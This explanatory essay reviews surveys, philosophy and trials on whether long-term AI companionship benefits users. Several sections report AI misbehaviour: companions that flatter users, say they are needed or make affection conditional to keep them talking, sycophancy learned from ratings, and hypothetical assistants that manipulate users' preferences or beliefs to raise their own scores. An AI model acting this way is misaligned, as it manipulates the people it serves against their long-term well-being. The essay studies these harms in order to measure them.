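# How to measure whether a long-term relationship with an AI does a person more good than harm

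## Long-term use of AI for company and advice, and why time spent is a poor measure of benefit

An AI companion is an AI system that a person uses repeatedly for company, emotional support or a felt relationship, whatever purpose it was sold for. The term includes ChatGPT when someone talks to it every night about a divorce, but not a companion app that someone installs and opens twice. Researchers tend to include duration in their definitions. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses one that requires the system to have enough social skill to "establish and maintain long-term relationships with users".

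People disagree about whether long-term relationships with AI do good, and the available records do little to settle this. The companies that run the systems know to the minute how long each person uses them, but they rarely find out how that person's life went afterwards.

### The forms of sustained use, and how common they are

According to Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026), companies build apps such as Replika, Character.AI and Nomi for relationships, with role-play and emotional continuity between conversations. Companies did not design general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as companions, but many people use them that way. Some people also return to an AI for advice about each new quarrel, job offer or worrying symptom, perhaps without feeling any bond with it, and after a year it has influenced dozens of their decisions.

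The best British figures come from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 2,028 adults, a sample representative of the UK census, before an experiment. In the previous year, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support. Most had used general assistants (68%, presumably of those users), while 5% had used products designed for companionship. The 33% includes anyone who tried it once. Only 8% did it weekly and 4% daily, so the share of adults with something like a standing relationship with an AI is closer to one in twelve than one in three.

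Estimates of how many American adults use AI for company or advice range from 4% to 27%, mostly because the surveys word their questions differently. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, found that 10% ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, found that 27% of internet-using adults had turned to a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including entertainment. Of that 27%, two-thirds had used it to entertain themselves, 38% had asked for advice on personal matters, and 20% had turned to it when lonely. The last two groups make up roughly 10% and 5% of internet-using adults, which is close to what Pew found.

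Estimates of romantic chat are harder to reconcile. The same calculation gives about 2% of internet-using adults, whereas *Counterfeit Connections*, from the Institute for Family Studies, reports that 19% of US adults have chatted with a simulated romantic partner.

In the Elon survey's tables, 65% of these users had been interacting with AI for at least a year, and 17% for three years or more (Rainie and Husser, 2026). The question covered AI use of any kind, so their personal use may have begun later. ChatGPT was the main chatbot for 54% of them and Character.AI for 1%, so a study limited to companion apps would miss most of these users.

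Young people use AI more for company and advice. One in five US adults under 30 say they get emotional support from chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). Gallup surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries with the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, and in November 2026 published a report on how young people make friends in person, online and with AI. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 68% of those surveyed had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. In most countries, young people were more likely to give that companionship a medium rating than a high or a low one.

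Surveys of teenagers report higher use of AI companions when they count anyone who has ever tried one. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* reports that 72% had used one at least once, but only about one in three had done so for social interaction and relationships. Far more people also try AI companionship than become attached. In a US and UK survey that Axios cites, nearly 80% of 18- to 34-year-olds had some experience of using chatbots for companionship. Fewer than 10% of those aged 25 to 34 felt an emotional bond with an AI system, and no other age group had a higher rate.

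### How preference training works

Developers of AI systems mostly let raters decide what a good reply is. A language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large body of writing. Developers then adjust it through preference training. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a paper calling for models that serve long-term well-being, describes the core of this method. Raters compare candidate replies to the same message and mark the one they prefer, and training makes similar replies more likely.

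In the classic version a second model learns to predict the raters' choices. It gives each reply a score, r, and developers fit the scores so that

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If two replies have equal scores, the predicted chance is 50%; if reply A scores one point higher, it is about 73%. Developers then adjust the chatbot until its replies earn higher scores.

The value of r depends only on what the rater can see at the time. Suppose a woman writes that her sister has forgotten her birthday again and that she means to stop speaking to her. Reply A says that her anger makes sense and that she deserves better. Reply B says the same and asks whether she has ever told her sister that the day matters to her. A rater may well prefer A. Whether the sisters are on speaking terms by Christmas doesn't affect r, because nobody collected that information. A conscientious rater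 could only guess at it.

Anderson and colleagues think training models on human ratings works well where a person can judge success on the spot, as with a clear explanation or code that runs. But on personal matters it pushes models toward sycophancy, meaning agreement or praise that the facts do not justify, because raters reward affirmation and the model learns to conflate sympathy with endorsement.

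Developers also can't easily switch to a better signal. Someone who receives 20 replies a day for six months has received about 3,600 of them. If she then reports that she is lonelier than before, it is hard to tell which replies were responsible. Engineers call this the credit-assignment problem. Anderson and colleagues argue that, in practice, training drifts toward whatever feedback is plentiful and immediate. There is some direct evidence that immediate feedback misleads. In a four-week experiment, Kirk and colleagues found that early ratings overestimate how engaging people will continue to find a model that tries to build a relationship with them.

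### Why companies count minutes, and what the minutes leave out

Engagement means how much and how often people use a product, measured by minutes, messages, return visits and subscriptions kept. Companies understandably track it because their servers log it for every user at almost no cost, so a team can see within days whether changing a feature made a difference. It also tracks income. Anderson and colleagues point out that a company that charges by use, or sets its teams targets for keeping customers, earns more when people keep talking, including those who would be better off talking less. Engagement is also some guide to quality, since people tend to stop using things that don't help them, and a companion can only help people who use it.

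A person may spend a lot of time with an AI whether it helps or harms them. Suppose people with bad backs recover after six visits to one physiotherapy clinic and stop coming, while at another the exercises do little but the massage is pleasant, so people come every week for a year. Measured by visits per patient, the second clinic would score more than eight times higher, even though it cures nobody. Similarly, an hour a day with an AI companion may be a housebound widower's only conversation, or it may be the reason a student no longer eats with her flatmates.

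Counting low use as success would be no better than counting high use. People with diabetes take insulin every day, and nobody regards that as a failure of the insulin. Some lonely people may likewise need company indefinitely, and a drop in their use might mean that they have found friends or that they have become too depressed to use the AI.

Social media gives some reason to doubt the argument that adults are the best judges of their own interests and show what is good for them by how they spend their time. Deseret News (2026), summarising that year's World Happiness Report, describes a sample of US college students, most of whom wished that social media platforms did not exist but used them because others did. The comparison with AI companions is imperfect, since people mostly use them in private and don't need one to hear about social events. But it does show that people can keep using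 something that they would not, on reflection, choose to have in their lives. Some AI users seem to have suspicions of their own. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center survey, 27% had the impression that their chatbot at times wanted to keep them talking, and 20% had used AI to check whether their use of AI was healthy or dependent.

Asking people how they felt after a conversation is a better measure of benefit than time spent, but it is still incomplete. In the same survey, 77% often or sometimes felt better after talking to AI. When Gottfried and colleagues asked chatbot users about their lives, 74% said chatbots neither help nor hurt their happiness, and only 16% said they help. For relationships with other people, 13% said chatbots help and 15% said they hurt. The two surveys cover different groups, and many of Pew's respondents use chatbots mainly to look things up, so the gap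 proves little by itself. Still, we would expect such a gap if pleasant conversations had little effect on the rest of people's lives.

### Measuring the person instead of the product

An outcome measure records something about a person's life or state, such as the number of evenings she spent with friends last week. Minutes of use record only how much she used the product. A company that takes those minutes as a sign that she is doing well is using them as a proxy, an easily measured quantity that stands in for one that is hard to measure. Proxies are often unavoidable (a doctor uses temperature to judge an infection), and they do no harm as long as they correlate with what they stand in for. Training a system to raise the proxy can weaken that correlation, because there are easier ways to add minutes than improving someone's life, such as ending every message with a question.

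Even a good measure of an outcome doesn't show what caused it. In the survey that Gault describes, young people who used AI as a friend also reported more loneliness. Because the survey questioned them only once, the researchers could not tell whether loneliness had led them to AI, whether AI had affected their social lives, or whether something else explained both.

A panel study questions the same people several times without assigning them to a treatment. If researchers ask 1,000 people about their loneliness and their AI use every January, they can see which changed first, although some other event, such as a broken engagement, might have changed both. Hwang and colleagues ran something close to a small panel. They had 110 people who already had AI companions chat with a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks and answer questions after each session. Over the four weeks, participants'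 perceptions of the new chatbot became more like their perceptions of their existing companions. But everyone used the same chatbot, so the study had no comparison group to show what would have happened without it.

A randomised trial supplies that comparison. Researchers assign people to conditions by chance, so they can attribute later differences to the condition. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to versions of one model that differed in how strongly they sought a relationship with the user. Lonely people were equally likely to land in any group, so loneliness at the start could not explain a difference between the groups at the end, beyond what chance allows.

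Studies use different questionnaires, and to compare their results researchers usually convert them into standard deviations. The standard deviation (SD) is the usual spread of scores in a group; where scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people fall within one SD of the average. The conversion is

effect in SDs = (average with the AI − average without it) / SD.

Suppose scores on a loneliness questionnaire have a standard deviation (SD) of 10, and after three months the group with an AI companion averages 38 and the group without one averages 40. The effect is −0.2 SD. A person of average loneliness who improved by that much would become less lonely than about 58% of the comparison group. Whether that improvement is worthwhile depends on what the person lost in other parts of their life.

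Five kinds of outcome bear on the question. Well-being covers how people feel from day to day and how they judge their lives as a whole. Social ties are a person's relationships with other people, and the main worry is social displacement, in which time or attention that would have gone to another person goes to an AI. Dependence is continued wanting or needing of the AI that is not matched by the enjoyment or benefit it gives. Autonomy in decisions concerns whether people who take advice from an AI for years still reach their own judgments, and whether the advice was good. Family formation covers whether people find partners, stay with them and have children. It is the slowest of the five to show any effect, and a month-long study cannot detect an effect on whether people marry.

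## Deciding what counts as a net benefit

An AI companion can leave someone happier but with fewer friends. Whether that is a net benefit depends on what is good for a person, which can't be determined by a questionnaire. Researchers have to decide this before they measure anything, along with whose benefit to count, over what period, and who has the right to judge. If they wait until they have the results, they can nearly always find a definition under which the product did well.

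### Three theories of well-being and one contented user

Suppose Martin, a divorced man of 52 who works from home, has spent his evenings with an AI partner for two years. He is content and says he wouldn't change anything. He has not eaten a meal with another person since the spring, and he no longer returns his sister's calls.

Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into three families, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Well-Being*. Hedonists think a life goes well to the extent that its pleasure outweighs its pain. Desire theorists think it goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Objective list theorists think that certain things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people beyond any pleasure or satisfied desire they bring.

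A hedonist would compare how Martin feels with how he would have felt without the AI. If his evenings used to be miserable and no longer are, he is better off by this measure. The usual objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give people any experiences they liked, such as writing a great novel, without their knowing that they were plugged in. Nozick thought plugging in would be a mistake because people want to do things, not just feel that they are doing them. Martin's case is milder because he knows he is talking to an AI. Hedonists can also reply that our intuitions about such a strange machine may be unreliable.

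A desire theorist would need to know exactly what Martin wants, because the relationship gives him pleasant company in the evenings but probably not someone who loves him. The philosopher Valerie Tiberius argues in the University of Minnesota's *Has Being Human Fallen Out of Style?* that the best friendships require people to care about each other for their own sake. She thinks chatbots can't currently do this, though they can be fun and give useful advice.

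Counting satisfied desires can also be a misleading measure of benefit. Derek Parfit imagined a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong craving for more of it every morning. Someone who takes it satisfies a strong desire every day, but hardly anyone would say that this makes his life better. An AI partner that made Martin crave its company at nine each evening, and then supplied it, would likewise score well by satisfying a craving it had created.

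Many desire theorists therefore give priority to what people want for their lives as a whole, or to what they would want if they knew the alternatives. The encyclopedia's example is an orphan raised in a monastery who turns down work as a gardener outside because he has no idea what that life would be like. Martin has had friends and a wife, so he knows roughly what he is missing, but a 16-year-old whose first close relationship is with an AI is more like the orphan.

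An objective list theorist would say that Martin lacks friendship and is worse off in that respect, however content he feels. He might still be better off overall if pleasure is also on the list and he would have had no friends without the AI either. Critics call this kind of theory elitist. Some philosophers respond with a hybrid theory, in which friendship benefits only people who enjoy or want it, and on that view Martin is missing less.

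The choice of theory affects even the choice of words. *Close Personal Relationships with People and Artifacts?* (Symons and Sanwoolu, 2025) defines loneliness as unchosen isolation together with a lack of goods that the person wants. By that definition, Martin may not be lonely. He could therefore count as a success in a study that measured only loneliness, but would count as a failure in one that measured only time with other people.

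Most cases are easier than Martin's. A woman who wants friends, feels wretched, and has lost touch with people since she began talking to an AI is worse off on all three theories. Researchers can avoid much of the philosophical dispute by measuring enough to apply each theory and claiming a clear benefit only when a person is better off on all three. For someone like Martin, they should report that he is happier and more isolated, and explain why if they call that a gain.

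### The needs-based answer

The psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci developed self-determination theory, in which people do well when they meet three basic needs. Autonomy is making choices that are really one's own, competence is the experience of mastering something, and relatedness is the experience of belonging and feeling connected to others.

*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) applies these needs to long relationships with AI. In such a relationship, the AI influences both what a person wants and how she judges what she gets. Developers who try to align an AI with someone's goals usually treat those goals as fixed and independent of the AI. Socioaffective alignment means aligning an AI with a person's goals while taking into account how the two influence each other.

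The corresponding failure is social reward hacking. In ordinary reward hacking, a system earns its reward in a way that defeats the purpose, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so it can clean up more mess. In the social version, an AI uses emotional cues to get longer conversations or better ratings at the expense of the person's long-term well-being. It can do this by flattering the person or making it painful to leave. Users interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described AI companions that told them they were needed and made love conditional on how much they put into the relationship. Kirk and colleagues think the problem may be most worrying when nobody intends it, because people are less likely to notice.

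They connect each need with a dilemma. For competence, the dilemma is whether an AI should give people what they want now or challenge them for their long-term benefit. Suppose Martin asks an AI to write a message to his sister. The AI can write it, which pleases him tonight, or ask what he would like to tell her, which takes him more effort now but may make him better at talking to her over time. A two-week study would probably favour writing the message for him, because it could end before any such improvement appeared.

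The dilemma for autonomy is how people can make their own choices within a relationship that keeps changing what they want. People take advice more readily from someone they feel close to, so a suggestion to change jobs is more persuasive from an AI partner than from a search engine. Friends influence us in the same way, often for the better. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell a legitimate change of mind from undue influence.

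For relatedness, the question is how to value good AI company alongside human bonds. An AI may partly meet the need by easing loneliness. It may also damage other relationships directly, as when a chatbot tells a man to leave his wife, or indirectly, if the user gets out of the habit of compromising. Some participants in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a study of young adults with AI partners, described relationships in which they could focus almost entirely on their own needs. The researchers suspect that this makes the give and take of human relationships feel like a burden. That is plausible, but the participants' accounts can't establish it, and Kirk and colleagues point out that loneliness often comes before a strong attachment to AI.

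The three needs make the question more manageable, but nobody knows how to weigh an hour of comfort tonight against a friendship next year. Researchers also have to decide whether feeling close to an AI counts towards relatedness. That decision determines whether Martin's need for relatedness is mostly met or almost entirely unmet. The safest course is to record closeness to people and closeness to the AI separately.

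The needs have a practical advantage because they may change sooner than a person's life as a whole. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, suggest using shifts in people's sense of autonomy, competence and relatedness as early signs of how they will fare. Researchers would first have to check that these shifts do predict how people fare.

### Whose benefit counts

Martin's sister has lost touch with him, and researchers who question only Martin will miss that. Families can also benefit, as when a woman who cares for her father is more patient with him after complaining to an AI for half an hour. Laukkonen and colleagues argue that we can't easily separate how well one person is doing from how well their family and society are doing.

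Researchers should measure the effects on the user separately from the effects on people close to them, rather than adding everyone's gains together. Suppose a care home gives a widow an AI companion, and her three children, who now worry less, visit once a month instead of once a week. She is somewhat sadder, and they each have more free time. The total benefit might well be positive, but few of us would say that the AI had been good for her.

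Some effects on society don't show up in either account. A village choir can carry on if one member stays at home with an AI, but if a third of them do, it may close, and members who have never used an AI lose it too. Comparing users with non-users in that village would not reveal the loss, because both groups lost the choir. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) raises a related worry, that people will bring unrealistic expectations from AI relationships to human ones.

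There is also the company that runs the AI. Its income is not a benefit to the user and belongs in neither account.

### How long a stretch of life to judge

Suppose Martin's AI encourages him to join that choir. He is anxious for the first three months, and each month he scores 2 points lower on a well-being scale than he would have without the AI. Then he makes friends, and he scores 1 point higher than he would have in every later month. The differences add up to −6 after three months, −3 after six, zero after nine and +3 after a year, so the AI looks harmful at six months and beneficial at twelve. An AI that soothed him and let him stay at home could easily show the opposite pattern. Researchers should therefore choose the time horizon in advance and publish the earlier results too.

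This sum gives every month equal weight. Some philosophers think a life that starts badly and improves is better than one that starts well and declines, even if both contain the same total well-being. Anyone who agrees should also look at whether the person's well-being is rising or falling when the study ends.

The horizon should also be long enough to include changes to the AI. Participants in *Large Language Lovers* (2026), a study of people with AI partners, felt that ChatGPT's move from GPT-4o to GPT-5 had left their partners with less autonomy, almost as if the company had silenced them. *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (2026) presents this as a moral problem, because a provider can rewrite what someone has a relationship with and doesn't have to answer for it within that relationship. Martin could ask a friend who changed why they had. If his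 contentment depends on a product that a company can alter overnight, it is less secure than confidence he could take to the choir.

### Who decides, and the charge of paternalism

Martin might reasonably object that researchers have no business telling him his contentment isn't enough. Laukkonen and colleagues, who include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, want AI that actively helps people flourish, but take this objection seriously. A company could build its own idea of a good life into a system, steer users towards it and present this as kindness. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Who's in Charge?* that an AI risks disempowering users if it substitutes its value judgments for theirs, even for benevolent reasons.

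One reply is that measuring people's lives is different from interfering in them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone can have a demanding view of what is good for people and still oppose all paternalism. A doctor can record that a patient smokes without taking away his cigarettes. Similarly, researchers may conclude that Martin is worse off while accepting that he can spend his evenings as he likes. This defends measurement well but training less well, because once developers train an AI towards a measure, the measure affects how the AI treats him.

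Training is easier to defend when users set the goals. Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish "consented guidance", in which people authorise a system to help them live up to their own higher goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else defines those goals. If Martin says in January that he wants to see more people, an AI that reminds him in March is hardly imposing on him.

Making such guidance opt-in protects people who don't want it, but the people who would gain most may be the least likely to sign up, and most users will probably keep the company's default. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that every design makes some actions easier and others harder, and so influences what people come to want. The company can't avoid responsibility by refusing to choose, because a default that maximises conversation is as much a choice as one that encourages people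 to go out.

Users could also have a right to override the guidance. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that and help her order fast food. Obeying at once would make her first instruction useless, but refusing would stop her from deciding what to have for dinner. A fair compromise would be to let her cancel the rule today with effect from tomorrow. The case for letting her decide is strong while she is a competent adult and the harm is mostly to herself. It is weaker for a child, and Sharma and colleagues accept that in an acute crisis a user's immediate safety should come before their empowerment.

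What counts as a net benefit also depends partly on what the AI is for. Earp and colleagues describe a chatbot that responds to a lonely, depressed user by changing the subject and recommending other sources of help. That may be appropriate for a maths tutor, but it looks like a serious fault in a wellness app. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) similarly proposes standards that fit a role, such as that of a good assistant, instead of simply matching one person's preferences. Users could then choose the role, and shared standards would define filling it well. This works best where a human profession already has such standards, and no profession sets them for romantic partners.

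### When the relationship has changed what the person wants

User-set goals, opt-in and the right to override all depend on what the user wants, which the AI may have changed. In Carroll and colleagues' continuation of Alice's story, her developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly without guilt and is truly satisfied, though she would have been horrified by this outcome when she first asked for help.

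They make the problem precise with another example. Bob rates each exposure to conspiracy theories at −100, but the first one turns him into a believer, and he rates every later one at +100. A system that adds up his ratings as he gives them maximises

Σ R_θt(a_t),

where a_t is what the system does at step t, θ_t is Bob's state of mind at that step, and R is the rating he gives in that state. Three exposures earn −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and each further one earns another 100. If leaving Bob alone earns nothing, the system does best by converting him.

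Using a different version of Bob as the judge doesn't solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing whose preferences count, and find that each one either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Five of the rules are directly relevant to someone like Martin.

| Whose judgment decides | Reason for choosing it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Martin at the start | An AI should serve the wishes he brought to it | It may hold him to wishes he would have outgrown |
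| Martin at each moment | He is the one living through it | The AI can score well by making him easier to please |
| Martin at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Any change passes if he ends up approving of it |
| Martin as he would have become without the AI | It allows for ordinary changes of mind | It gives no credit if the AI helps him to want better things |
| Every possible Martin, compared with no AI | No version of him has grounds for complaint | Often the AI may do nothing at all |

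Suppose that two years ago Martin hoped to remarry, and now he says human partners aren't worth the trouble. He may have learned something true about himself. Or two years with an AI partner that never disagrees may have made ordinary people seem like hard work. He would endorse his present life just as sincerely either way, so we can't tell from his endorsement which happened.

A change in what someone wants is not in itself a reason to dismiss their endorsement. Having a child changes what people want more than almost anything else, and we don't discount a mother's love because her child caused it. How the change came about matters more. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) points out that people have preferences about how their preferences are formed. It draws on an argument that hidden influence violates autonomy because people who are unaware of it can't correctly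 understand why they want what they want. Manipulation and induced addiction fail that test, while learning and deliberate self-improvement pass.

So we might explain to Martin how his AI works, including any features the company added to keep him talking, and then ask him again. If he still endorses the relationship, his answer should count for more. It would not be conclusive, because people can recognize an influence and still be affected by it. One participant in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* suspected the platform was nudging users to chat, yet had come to feel that the AI's whole sense of time depended on their conversations.

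Sharma and colleagues provide some evidence that people can endorse conversations that may harm them. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, looking for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Even the most common type of severe case appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

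They also found about 50 cases in which users sent personal messages that the AI had written or coached. Many of these users regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me". In about 50 other cases, users adopted false beliefs that the AI had validated, and most of them kept believing them. Asking people afterwards whether they were glad of the conversation would have caught many of the harms in the first group but few in the second. The researchers could see only what users said within a single conversation, so some of these users may have given up their false beliefs later.

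This suggests giving regret more weight than approval. If Martin looks back and wishes he had spent the two years differently, that is strong evidence against a net benefit, since an AI that aims to please has no reason to produce regret. His approval is weaker evidence of a benefit, because such an AI could produce it without helping him.

Kanwal and Tran build something similar into their mathematical sketch. An AI should improve a person's estimated well-being, subject to the condition

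D(τ; θ_T) < ε,

where τ is the course of events, θ_T is what the person wants at the end, D is how dissatisfied they are when they look back, and ε is the most dissatisfaction we are prepared to accept. They add further conditions, including limits on how far the AI may shift someone's preferences and beliefs, and on how much conflict it may create between short-term wants and deeper values. Without those limits, an AI could meet the condition simply by lowering Martin's expectations. Nobody yet knows how to measure most of these quantities, but the structure seems right to me as a rule for weighing evidence: a benefit should survive the person's later judgment, and that judgment should not be the only test.

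Researchers can ask people at the start which changes in themselves they would welcome and which they would regret. They can repeat the questions later and ask similar people without an AI companion the same questions, since anyone's wishes may change over two years.

### What a set of measures should do

- Record how people feel, whether they are getting what they want from life, and how they are doing in friendship, health and competence, without merging these into one score at the outset.
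- Distinguish closeness to other people from closeness to the AI.
- Report effects on family and friends separately from effects on the user, and leave out the provider's income.
- Cover a period that researchers choose in advance, including, where possible, a time when the AI changes or is unavailable.
- Ask about people's goals before they become attached, and let both their earlier and later answers count.
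- Include some facts that don't depend on the user's opinion of the AI, such as how often they see friends.
- Tell users which outcomes the system promotes, and let them refuse.

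## Choosing the comparison, the study design and the length of follow-up

Ben Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that the effect of using a chatbot depends on what would have happened otherwise. Researchers know this well, but he thinks it is often left out of headlines and policy. For example, if Martin had never started talking to an AI partner, he might have spent his evenings watching television, or he might have got bored and rung his sister. The AI looks good compared with watching television but bad compared with ringing his sister.

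### What to compare the AI with

A trial with first-semester university students shows how much the comparison matters. In *Is a random human peer better than a highly supportive chatbot...?*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 296 students to one of three daily activities for two weeks: texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend", or writing a single sentence about their day. According to the University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), only the students who texted another person reported lower loneliness afterwards, and the chatbot did no better than the one-sentence diary.

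Without the diary group, we would know that the chatbot did worse than a stranger but not whether it did any good. PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness* calls the diary an active control, a minor task that lets researchers rule out the effect of keeping a routine or writing down one's thoughts.

National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* describes a trial in which researchers gave Therabot, a therapy chatbot, to 106 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder, and put 104 others on a waiting list. A psychologist objected in a letter to MindSite News that the comparison group did nothing and that Therabot's developer ran the study. Her point about the waiting list is a good one if we want to know whether Therabot offers anything beyond a daily chance to talk. It matters less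 to someone waiting for treatment who wants to know whether to use a chatbot in the meantime.

| Comparison | What it can tell us |
|---|---|
| No AI | Whether people do better with the AI than in their usual lives |
| A diary or a word game | Whether the conversations add anything to a daily routine |
| A different AI | Which version a company should offer |
| A human stranger | Whether the AI does as well as human contact that is easy to arrange |
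| A therapist | Whether it could replace professional care for people who can get it |

To judge net benefit, a study should mainly compare life with the AI to people's usual lives without it, because those are what the AI replaces. Adding an active control is useful because it helps explain any benefit.

"No AI" is hard to arrange when everyone has a phone. Suppose 80% of the people offered a companion use it, but 30% of the comparison group find one for themselves, and loneliness in the two groups differs by 0.10 SD. The offer changed the behaviour of only half the people, so the effect on them is about

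0.10 / (0.80 − 0.30) = 0.20 SD.

This assumes that the offer affects people only by getting them to use the AI. Researchers should report both the smaller figure, which describes the effect of offering a companion, and the larger one, which describes the effect on people who use it because of the offer.

### Five ways to study the effect

The most direct design gives some people access to an AI and others something else. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to a companion chatbot or a control group. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), which summarises the trial, reports that participants chatted or played word games every day for 21 days. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships. Four weeks after the study ended, the word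 games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot.

In the chatbot group, people who saw the AI as more human also reported larger effects on their dealings with other people. This part of the result is only a correlation, because nobody assigned them to see it that way. The same difficulty limits the whole design, since researchers can assign people to use a chatbot but not to grow fond of it. Most of the people they recruit would also never have looked for a companion.

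Researchers can avoid that problem with a deactivation experiment, in which they recruit people who are already attached to an AI and pay a random half of them to stop using it for a few weeks. But results from the first fortnight reflect the pain of losing the AI as well as life without it. Harm may also continue after someone stops using the AI. If Martin's friends drifted away over two years, a month without his AI partner won't bring them back, and researchers could wrongly conclude from a short experiment that the AI had never harmed him. The most attached users may also refuse to take part.

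A third design gives everyone an AI and varies how it behaves, as Kirk and colleagues did when they adjusted how strongly a model sought a relationship with the user. Developers can act on the results directly because they control the behaviour. But if all the versions harm people slightly, the trial will only identify the least harmful one.

Panel studies can follow people for years in relationships they chose. Comparing each person with herself at other times removes the influence of anything stable, such as shyness, but not of events during the study, such as a job loss or a bereavement. So although *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being through less contact with people, this does not establish that the companionship caused the lower well-being.

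### What conversation logs can show

A company's logs cover far more people than any trial. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab used a language model to analyse over 3 million ChatGPT conversations without any person reading them. The model labelled each conversation for features such as whether the user seemed lonely or the assistant had used a pet name. The researchers focused on Advanced Voice Mode, in which people talk to ChatGPT aloud, and compared randomly chosen users of this mode with "power users", who had been among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day.

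Among roughly 6,000 power users who mostly spoke English, most showed any given sign of emotional use rarely or never. The top tenth showed such signs regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. An average over all users would have hidden these heavier emotional users.

The researchers also tracked power users for up to three months. The signs mostly stayed level or became less frequent, but became more frequent for a small group. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model or events in those people's lives had caused the increase. OpenAI's records didn't include even basic facts such as gender, and logs contain only what people tell the AI.

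A survey can add some of the information missing from usage logs. Phang and colleagues got 4,076 replies to a questionnaire that popped up on the ChatGPT website, and linked them to the logs. People who called ChatGPT a friend had more emotional conversations with it. However, people who answer a pop-up may differ from the many who close it.

Logs can also make a feature look responsible for behaviour that people brought to it, because people who already differ choose different features. This is called selection. Most of the emotional signs were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text. But when the researchers randomly assigned people to use voice or text, they found no clear evidence that voice made people more emotional. They concluded that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice.

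### The MIT and OpenAI trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that trial in full. The 981 people who completed it were 40 years old on average, and 72% had never used a companion chatbot. They received ChatGPT accounts running GPT-4o, were told to use them for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and earned $100 for finishing.

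The trial randomly assigned each person to one of three modes of talking to the chatbot and one of three kinds of conversation. The modes were text, a voice with a neutral, professional manner, and a more expressive and emotionally engaging voice. One conversation group could discuss anything. Another got a personal prompt each day, such as reflecting on what they were most grateful for, and the third got impersonal prompts, such as how historical events had shaped modern technology. This made nine groups of about 109 people. The design is efficient because the comparison between text and voice can use everyone in the trial, whatever they talked about.

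The researchers measured four outcomes with questionnaires. At the start, participants averaged 2.22 for loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4, and 3.23 for socialising with other people on a scale from 0 to 5. Emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that causes trouble elsewhere in life, were both low. The researchers first measured these two after a week of use, so the starting scores for both include any effect of that week.

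Fang and colleagues published the paper in March 2025 and revised it in October. The two versions are based on the same participants but give quite different impressions.

| | March 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent with the chatbot | Held constant in the main analysis | No longer held constant |
| Voice compared with text | Voice seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence, but less so at high use | No significant effect |
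| Personal compared with open conversation | Slightly more loneliness, less dependence | No difference after correction |
| People who chose to use it more | Worse on all four outcomes | Still worse |

The October analysis is better than the March one, in which the researchers compared people in different groups who had spent equal time with the chatbot. The assigned mode itself affected how much time people spent. People with text averaged 4.35 minutes a day, and people with the engaging voice averaged 6.16. Matching people at six minutes a day therefore compares unusually keen text users with typical users of the engaging voice, which loses much of the benefit of random assignment. Because keener users tended to do worse, the comparison also makes text look bad.

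The March figures suggest that this could account for the whole advantage of voice on loneliness. With time held constant, people with the engaging voice scored 0.03 points lower than people with text. Each extra daily minute went with a score about 0.03 points higher, if the paper's coefficient is per minute, as its graphs suggest. The engaging-voice group spent 1.81 more minutes a day, so without holding time constant the difference is about

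−0.03 + (0.03 × 1.81) ≈ +0.02 points,

which is close to nothing on a scale from 1 to 4. The same sum for the neutral voice gives almost exactly zero.

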